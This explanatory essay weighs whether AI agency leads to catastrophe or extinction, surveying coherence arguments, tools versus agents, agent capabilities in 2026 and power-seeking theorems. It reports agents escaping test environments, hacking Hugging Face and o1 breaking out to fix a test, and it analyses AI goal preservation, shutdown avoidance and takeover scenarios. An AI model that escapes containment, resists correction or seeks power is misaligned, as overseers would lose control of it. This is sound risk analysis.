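# Does AI agency by itself imply catastrophe or extinction, and who has to prove it?

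## What is claimed when people say AI agents could end humanity?

Some AI researchers believe that AI systems which pursue goals on their own could one day kill every human being or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others put the chance at close to zero. Specialists had argued about this for years with little public attention until Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought the debate to the general public on September 8, 2026. Coxon had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that those developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

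Within a day, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

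In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon's post had over 150 million views two days after it appeared. She attributed part of its reach to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She also complained that Coxon gave no proof or specific examples. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, other readers saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing.

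In a chart dated September 9 and based on about 2,300 responses, Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democrats, reported that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites the figure and notes that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Neither result amounts to agreement with Hubinger, because a person can expect AI to "threaten" survival "eventually" and still think that one chance in ten within a decade is far too high.

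Hubinger's own sentence is also open to misreading, except for the words "kill all humans." "We believe" reports opinions at Anthropic, which may be sincere but wrong. "AI" covers everything from spam filters to machines that nobody has built. In a follow-up that Fox LA quoted in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger explained that he considers the risk from present models low, and that he fears a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. "Could" doesn't specify a probability. The 10% comes in the next sentence, and it is one man's estimate, as The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, not a company forecast or a measurement.

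### Agency

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps, choosing its own actions and adjusting when obstacles arise. Asking how much agency a machine has is therefore usually more useful than asking whether it is an agent.

A thermostat has a trace of agency. It holds a room at 20 degrees by turning the heat on and off, but if the boiler breaks, it can only keep sending the same signals. A chatbot that answers one question about tenancy law is far more sophisticated but hardly has more agency, and in one respect it has less, because it stops after replying and leaves the next step to the reader. (A system that only answers or predicts when asked, and does not act in the world towards goals, is a tool AI.) Suppose a company asks an AI agent in the morning to have its booking system running on a new database by evening. The agent reads the code, makes a plan, changes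 files and runs the tests. When forty tests fail, it works out that the plan was wrong, makes another and carries on, without being told to take any of these particular steps. That is a good deal of agency, though well short of what it would take to run the company for a year.

The chatbot and the software agent may contain the very same language model. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes how the agent works. An ordinary computer program sends the model a description of the goal and of how things currently stand, and asks for a next step. The program carries out whatever comes back, records the result and asks again. So agency belongs to the whole arrangement of model, loop and tools, and a developer can add a lot of it without touching the model. (Training matters as well, since a model that loses the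 thread after ten steps makes a poor agent in any loop.)

Newport thinks that Hubinger's "AI" means one narrow kind of agent, the kind behind the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Those agents had hacking tools and a model with its refusals removed. Few checks limited what they could do, and they ran for days with nobody watching. Only the long unsupervised runs and the persistence that Newport says their developers program in are matters of agency. Hacking tools and missing refusals make an agent more dangerous without making it more agentic. Newport's reading also fits badly with Hubinger's follow-up, which was about systems that do not exist yet. But Newport is right that millions of programmers use agents every day without anyone fearing human extinction, and any argument from agency to disaster has to account for that.

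Agency is also easy to confuse with intelligence. A chatbot may be trained on more legal text than any solicitor has read, but it stops pursuing any goal once it has replied. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature all winter without any intelligence. The fear of AI agents is about systems that are both highly agentic and highly intelligent.

Whether an AI agent is conscious is a separate question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that occur to people when they first think about the subject. In one sense of the word, the software agent does "want" the tests to pass, because it keeps trying things until they do. It moves the booking system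 to the new database whether or not it feels anything while trying.

Agency does not imply malice either. An agent told to free up disk space may delete the only copy of somebody's medical records without any ill will. This is a small case of misalignment, in which a system has goals, or behaves in ways, that its makers did not intend and would not want. The instrumental convergence thesis does not assume malice either. It holds that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources.

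### Grades of harm

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Markov Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at harm affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. The harm need not be fatal. The paper's AI examples include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies, and its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population before the continent recovered.

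Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes both, as well as any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

Writers use "x-risk", short for existential risk, in different ways. Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI, while Grey and Segerie also include permanent disempowerment. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls this inconsistency a major problem in the whole debate and credits Hubinger with at least being clear.

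Marks's phrase, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", was less clear. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes those might be. In Marks's defence, a person deciding whether to slow AI down may not need to separate the ways everything could be lost. But as a claim that somebody has to support, "extinction or something similarly bad" is weaker than "extinction", because more outcomes would make it true. The difference can be large. In AI Impacts' older *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI lab gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent disempowerment. Asked about "extinction or similarly bad outcomes", this person would presumably have said 85% or more, and a careless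 headline writer could then have reported that number as the chance that everyone dies.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who was then joining OpenAI's board, warned of permanently losing control of superintelligence and said that in that event "most people could die". Semafor ran the remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). If seven billion people died and a billion lived on under machines they could not overrule, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, did tell the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable". But his illustration, which Benthall quotes, was that anyone curious about no longer being the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. That illustrates disempowerment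 rather than extinction, since chickens have almost no control over their lives but outnumber people.

People also disagree about whether every form of permanent disempowerment would be "similarly bad" to extinction. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith distinguishes AI that would kill us from AI that would leave us "comfortably impotent". He compares the second outcome to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which machines run civilization and look after the people in it, and finds it sad in some ways but not particularly terrifying.

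### Four claims

When somebody says that AI agents will be the end of us, at least four claims are in play:

1. Strong AI agency is possible. Someone could build systems that pursue goals for months or years, over many kinds of work, at least as well as capable people do.
2. Strong AI agency is inevitable. Someone will build such systems, whatever anybody now decides.
3. Strong AI agency leads to catastrophe or worse.
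4. The outcome is extinction, and not something that part of humanity survives.

Each of these claims needs its own support. Engineering results bear on whether such systems are possible. Whether they are inevitable depends more on money, rivalry between states and what governments can enforce. Showing that they lead to catastrophe requires explaining where the agents' goals come from and why nobody manages to stop them. Showing that they lead to extinction requires explaining why nobody would survive, which evidence about software alone cannot do. Benthall similarly treats risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. If the hazard is an engineered virus, biologists have to say whether it could kill everyone. Domination by machines raises different questions for different experts.

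In practice people accept some of these claims and reject others. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters seriously, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but still expects them to do a great deal of harm. Coxon suggested that the world may need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which suggests he doesn't think strong agents are inevitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) goes much further than Coxon on the danger, predicting that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result "will be an unprecedented catastrophe". This prediction is conditional, so it leaves open whether the development of such AI is inevitable.

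AI could also help end humanity without being an agent. People who wanted to kill everyone could ask a tool AI about viruses and do the rest themselves. Franzen thinks such misuse is much more likely than an AI turning on humanity by itself. But evidence about misuse is not evidence about AI agents with their own goals.

Most of the public warnings used the word "could", which does not imply "will". A delivery van could crash on any trip, but the depot still expects it back. Getting from "could" to "probably will" requires numbers. If the chance of a crash is one in ten thousand per trip, "could crash" is true both of a single trip, which is very unlikely to end in a crash, and of ten thousand trips, which have about a 63% chance of at least one.

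The same goes for a chain of steps. The probability of extinction by way of AI agents is a product:

P(extinction) = P(strong agency) × P(catastrophe or worse, given strong agency) × P(extinction, given both)

If each factor is above zero, so is the product, but it could still be one in a billion. Hubinger claims much more than "could", because he puts the product above 10%. Multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger, so anyone who agrees with him must put every factor above 10% too. Suppose someone gives even odds that strong agents arrive within the decade, and even odds of catastrophe or worse if they do. To match Hubinger's estimate, this person must also put the probability that the disaster kills everyone above 40%.

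Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no proof concerns the burden of proof in an argument. Whoever makes a claim must give adequate grounds for it, and others may decline to accept it without them. Coxon's question to lab researchers, whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", concerns the burden of proof in a decision. Somebody must give adequate grounds for an action, and if nobody does, a default applies, such as waiting or going ahead.

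## Are highly agentic AI systems inevitable, or only possible?

People who call strong AI agents inevitable may mean that any sufficiently capable system has to be an agent. They may mean that companies, armies and customers want agents so badly that somebody will build them. Or they may mean that no law, treaty or boycott could stop people from building them. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other two. The claim about capability is the most far-reaching, because if it were true, a very intelligent tool AI would be impossible.

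### Does capability force a system to have goals?

The best-known argument that highly agentic AI systems are inevitable starts from a swindle called a money pump. Suppose a system owns item A and 100 units of money. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one unit for the swap. "Prefers" here means only that the system reliably picks one thing over the other. A trader offers it C for A and one unit, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The system then pays the trader a second unit to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now owns A again but has only 97 units. After 33 such rounds, it has one unit left.

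Preferences that run in a circle break a rule that decision theorists call transitivity. A system could avoid circles by giving every outcome a number, its utility, since numbers always line up from low to high. Where it is unsure what will happen, it would weight each utility by its probability and choose the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is a state the world might be in, P(s) is its probability, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the system takes action a in that state. The total is the action's expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions:

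- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

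Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In a summary that the blog Thinking Complete (2019) quotes, he argues that strong enough optimization would remove any self-defeating behaviour that is easy to detect, so people should not expect to predict where an advanced agent's choices will be incoherent. The agent could still make mistakes too subtle for humans to spot. Others went further and concluded that a capable system will maximize expected utility, so it will pursue some goal with all its resources and therefore seek power.

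But Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that any system can be described as maximizing expected utility. Let h be the whole history so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the system would take action a after that history, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets the top score at every step by doing what it does anyway. For example, a printer that jams on every third page maximizes a utility function that assigns a point to each of those jams. The victim of the money pump is also a maximizer if it wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and thought each of them worth a unit.

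So the formula alone predicts nothing about what a system will do. It starts to make predictions once we also assume that the utilities concern simple facts about the world, such as how many parcels arrive on time. But that comes close to assuming the agency that the argument was meant to prove. Shah denied only that intelligence implies goals, and left open that people might build goal-directed systems on purpose.

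In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace replied to Shah that the pressure towards coherence still matters. Her reply looks fairly strong given how developers train agents. They set a task, let the system work and grade the result, for instance by whether the software passes its tests. A system that keeps swapping one plan for another and back again fails, so training makes this behavior rarer. But the argument then depends on how systems are trained, and the money pump only illustrates it. A developer who graded a system only on the accuracy of its answers would put much less pressure on it to steer events. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

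The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. Writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the theorems people cite to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk a pointless loss, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. The "Dutch book" results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

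Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may well still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such gaps could seem to expose people to a money pump. Someone who owns the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can prevent this by never choosing anything they like less than something they have already turned down. Under this policy, they would keep the album after the first swap, because they like the egg alone less than the egg with the dollar. Thornley shows that following this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows what offers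 are coming, can think ahead and has transitive strict preferences. So an agent can be immune to money pumps of this kind without maximizing expected utility.

Shah and Thornley describe an agent's options differently, so Shah holds that every system counts as a maximizer, while Thornley holds that some agents cannot. Shah can treat getting an egg after turning down an egg with a dollar as a different outcome from just getting an egg, so he can always find utilities that fit the agent's choices. Thornley keeps the descriptions fixed. On either approach, being hard to exploit doesn't imply pursuing one goal above all else. This is a limit on what the argument shows, and it doesn't guarantee how machines will behave. An agent with a few gaps in its preferences could still run a company or cause one to fail.

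Adam Bales, also a philosopher, doubts that developers would even want to remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three factory sites X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Such boards survive, presumably because hardly anybody can offer them the ruinous series of trades. Real swindlers mostly lie, and coherent preferences don't protect anyone against lies. Making a system perfectly coherent also takes time from other improvements, such as teaching it about the stock market. Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI systems some way towards coherence, especially in situations they encounter often.

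In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) is also sceptical of the coherence argument, and finds it "not at all obvious" that every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. But he thinks people will probably choose to build agents, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

### Tools, agents and services

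The proposal to build AI that isn't an agent goes back at least to 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he didn't recommend donating to the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that it simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes, but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and he decides whether to follow it.

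Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The tool then displays the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps in almost all modern software, so he thought even an AI with general intelligence should by default run as a tool. In his view, such an AI could be extraordinarily useful and would have no motive to trick anybody.

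Separating the calculation from what is done with its result makes tools possible, but it also makes them easy to turn into agents. A programmer can replace the step that displays the result with one that carries it out, and leave the rest unchanged. Newport describes a loop that works this way, in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step and then executes it.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay online by 2017, that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. If people account for a share h of the time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseers cause half of its delay can therefore at most double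 its speed. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it, so checking takes a tenth of the total time. If a better AI does the job in nine minutes, checking takes 87% of the time, and a firm has a strong reason to skip it.

People also lose the ability to check the AI's choices. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want results rather than advice, just as a driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination.

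On intelligence, Gwern argues that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that analyses results as they come in can often stop after testing a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. A system that chooses its own examples, experiments and computations has a similar advantage. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions. Gwern is right about performance, provided the agent has enough experience to learn when to hold back, but the extra actions that let an agent do better than a tool also let it do damage.

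Later developments support parts of both views. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting text, without acting on anything, so prediction alone can produce a great deal of intelligence. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents after this kind of training. More recently, developers have made large gains by training models on tasks with checkable results, which fits Gwern's argument.

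A tool AI might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool AI that has to find the best plan using the resources its owner has. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan could well be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. The AI doesn't need wishes of its own to recommend this, and the owner can still refuse.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and denies that engineers can get docile tools just by wishing for them. It claims that AIs become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. One example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Such incidents are evidence that training a system to solve hard problems can produce drive that nobody asked for, though they don't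 show that developers tried hard to avoid it. The page also says that labs are trying to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether anybody needs a general agent. He describes a growing range of AI services, each of which performs some task, such as developing new services. A drug company that wants a new antibiotic, for example, could use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict side effects, while managers choose among the candidates. Together the services might outdo any human team, though none would pursue a goal beyond its own task. AI services could speed up AI research in the same way, without a single machine that rewrites itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

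Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler with realizing early that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services and not as one inscrutable, independent agent (*Import AI 441*, 2026). The full title of that issue continues "My agents are working. Are yours?", so some of the services evidently now have a fair amount of agency. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler also assumes that someone will eventually build a general agent, "if only for the lulz" (for fun), and hopes that strong AI services will by then be around to help people contain it. His model therefore counts against the claim that capability requires agents, but it gives little reason to doubt that somebody will make them.

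### Agents in December 2026

The market has since settled part of the argument. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

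The 27 hours measure how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the model runs. Nobody knows whether that figure will also double every 3.6 months, but if it did, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) about a year later. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that no one will check.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are less impressive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's 27-hour figure came from tasks with checkable answers, whereas research requests are often less clear-cut. The success rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the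 code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't cover research as a whole.

Consumers also have agents. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

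Gwern was therefore right that companies would build agents and that people would want them. Today's agents are still far from being able to run a business for years without help. There will be more money in building agents as they get better, but demand alone doesn't make it possible to build one that can do this.

### Could anybody prevent it?

Showing that no policy could prevent strong agents would require ruling out every policy, including untried ones. Karnofsky considered the objection that people racing for power would launch agents regardless, and answered that the remedy would then be security measures to stop them. How hard that would be depends on which part of the agent one tries to control. A competent programmer can write a simple agent loop in an afternoon, so a ban on loops would be nearly impossible to enforce. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres that are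 hard to hide and that only a few companies can afford. Governments could therefore control training more easily, at least until somebody publishes a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download.

Others have tried to design something better for developers to build. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues propose a non-agentic system that they call Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations so far, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part tries to please the user or bring anything about. The inference machine doesn't bet everything on the likeliest theory, either. It averages over them, weighting each by its probability given the data:

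P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to help human scientists, and also as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do. Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm. On the likelier theory, with a probability of 90%, the files are duplicates and deleting them does no harm. On the other theory they are the only copies of patients' records, and deletion has a 90% chance of doing serious harm. A system that trusted its best theory would let the agent go ahead. Averaging gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9, or a 9% chance of harm, so Scientist AI would block the deletion. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

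One objection is that a user could wrap Scientist AI in a loop like Newport's, repeatedly asking it which next step is most likely to achieve some goal. The combination would be an agent even if Scientist AI alone is not. Bengio's design would still help, because the goal would come from a person rather than being picked up unnoticed in training. Scientist AI could also estimate how harmful each step would be, but a user could choose not to ask. Scientist AI is a plan for a trustworthy tool, and keeping it a tool would still require controlling who uses it and how. Gwern's commercial argument also applies, because a company that sells advice has to compete with companies that sell finished work.

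*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, decides which tools to call and with what inputs, and decides whether to carry on with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code of its own. Mitchell and her colleagues ask developers not to build systems at this level. They argue that the risks to people grow with each bit of control handed over, and they single out threats to human life. One of their examples comes from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People cross-checked the warning and found that it was false,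 but a fully autonomous system might have left nobody in a position to do so.

Their ranking already puts the coding agents that millions of programmers use at or near the top, because these agents write and run code all day. In that sense the recommendation came too late. But the ranking omits much of what makes an agent more or less worrying. It gives the same rank to an agent that writes and runs code for ten minutes in a sealed test environment and one that does so for a week with a company's bank details.

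### What people can still decide

AI agents already exist, and it is hard to imagine a policy that would eliminate them. How much agency to give them is still open and depends on many separate decisions: how long an agent runs before someone checks its work, which accounts it can use, whether it keeps its memory between jobs, how broad a goal it gets, and whether it may start copies of itself or help train its successor. Developers and users make these decisions every time they set up an agent, and they can change most of them the next day.

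Some of the limits are much less burdensome than Gwern's argument implies. Suppose a job takes an agent 200 steps, and three of them are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. At a minute per approval, a person would need three hours and 20 minutes to approve every step. Approving only the irreversible ones would take three minutes, which a firm might gladly accept. But somebody has to know in advance which steps are irreversible, and the person approving them has to read the requests rather than click "yes" out of habit, a problem Gwern illustrates with chess players.

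Other decisions concern systems that do not exist yet. An agent that could conduct AI research for months without supervision would be far more agentic than today's consumer agents and coding assistants, and only a few companies could train one. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set that date itself and could postpone it, but if it did so alone, a competitor might build one first.

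## Does having goals lead an AI system to seek power?

An agent that fetches coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch anything once it's off. Agents that book flights or look for new antibiotics have the same reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some means are useful for almost any goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this as a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

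Besides survival, Tarsney lists resources, information, better thinking, open options and the preservation of one's own goals. The last is the least obvious. Suppose a system's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, and its owner plans to change that goal to minimizing them. The change would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent it. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of these means are forms of power, since each increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals.

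Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If he is right, we can't infer from a system's intelligence that it wants what is good for people, but we could still infer that it will probably seek power, even without knowing any of its goals.

### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Bostrom defined convergent means as ones that "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference and separates three claims:

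1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

It is hard to deny that power would help an agent achieve any given goal, but it may help very little. If an agent already succeeds at fetching coffee 99% of the time, taking over the building can raise its success rate by at most one percentage point.

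Whether agents will pursue power is harder to settle, because an agent can have many goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares more about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law than about the money. The money-pump argument doesn't rule out agents with similar priorities. Even if every capable agent had to maximize expected utility, its utility function could give great weight to other people's welfare.

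The claim about disempowering humanity is also about how much power an AI system would seek. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he wants his employer to pay him every month. Far fewer people pursue money at great expense to others, and very few want total and permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they might fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

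Someone who fears AI agents can fairly reply that Thorstad has scruples because he is human, and that a machine might have none. But this reply makes the prediction of power-seeking depend on the agent not caring much about people, when it was supposed to hold whatever the agent's goals were. Defenders of the prediction have tried to prove that seeking power is best for most possible goals, and have also argued that training is likely to produce goals without scruples.

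### What the theorems count

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and it collects the reward attached to the state it is in. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 measures how patient the agent is, because a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its full value. For example, a reward of 8 that is two steps away is worth 2 now if γ is 0.5, and 7.84 if γ is 0.99.

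Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and let V*(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it always acts in the best possible way. Turner and his colleagues define the power that a state gives the agent as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, so power is the ability to do well at many different goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets its current state's reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, since an endless stream of rewards adds up to a very large total when future rewards are barely discounted.

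Here is a small example. An agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms. It can stay in whichever room it chooses. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others and from the same uniform distribution. (The shutdown state has a reward too, because some goals are best served if the agent is off.)

In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward r forever, so its total is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, which is 1/2 on average. From the corridor, the agent can pick the best of the three rooms, and the highest of three random rewards is 3/4 on average. So the agent has more power in the corridor (0.75) than in the shutdown state (0.5).

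A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Shutdown is best for it only if the shutdown state has the highest of the four final rewards. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best in one case out of four, and avoiding it is better in the other three. If the agent had no patience (γ = 0), it would look only one step ahead and compare shutdown with the corridor, and each would be better half the time.

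In this example, three quarters of random reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and his colleagues use "most reward functions" in a slightly different sense, which doesn't require drawing rewards at random. Any four rewards, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be distributed over the shutdown state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The 9 goes to the shutdown state in six of them and to a room in the other 18. "Most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if, for every starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding it as favour entering it. Every rearrangement counts once, even if nobody would ever build a system with those rewards, as Turner and his colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

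The general theorems cover much larger worlds, provided that they have a certain symmetry. One set of options has to contain a copy of the other, so that renaming states could turn the smaller set into part of the larger. The corridor meets this condition because one of its rooms can stand in for the shutdown state. Another of the paper's examples is a version of Pac-Man with the same maze and ghosts, but with rewards attached to the states of the game in place of the usual score. A patient player should then avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, because death leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

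These results aren't true merely by definition, because the move that gives an agent more power is sometimes the wrong one. In one of the paper's small worlds, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, but north is the better move for only a third of random reward functions. For the others, it is a detour that gives the agent options it doesn't need.

Turner and his colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they do not yet understand when power-seeking, as they define it, leads an agent to disempower others. Their proofs concern agents that always find the best policy in a finite world they can fully observe, and real trained systems rarely find the best policy. They state outright that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

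### Counting sheep

Thorstad points out that "power" in these theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales will seek power in this sense too. The theorems therefore don't show that a powerful agent would use its position against people. At best they show that it would avoid shutdown. That matters a great deal if the agent is already doing something terrible, but it doesn't explain why an agent would do something terrible in the first place.

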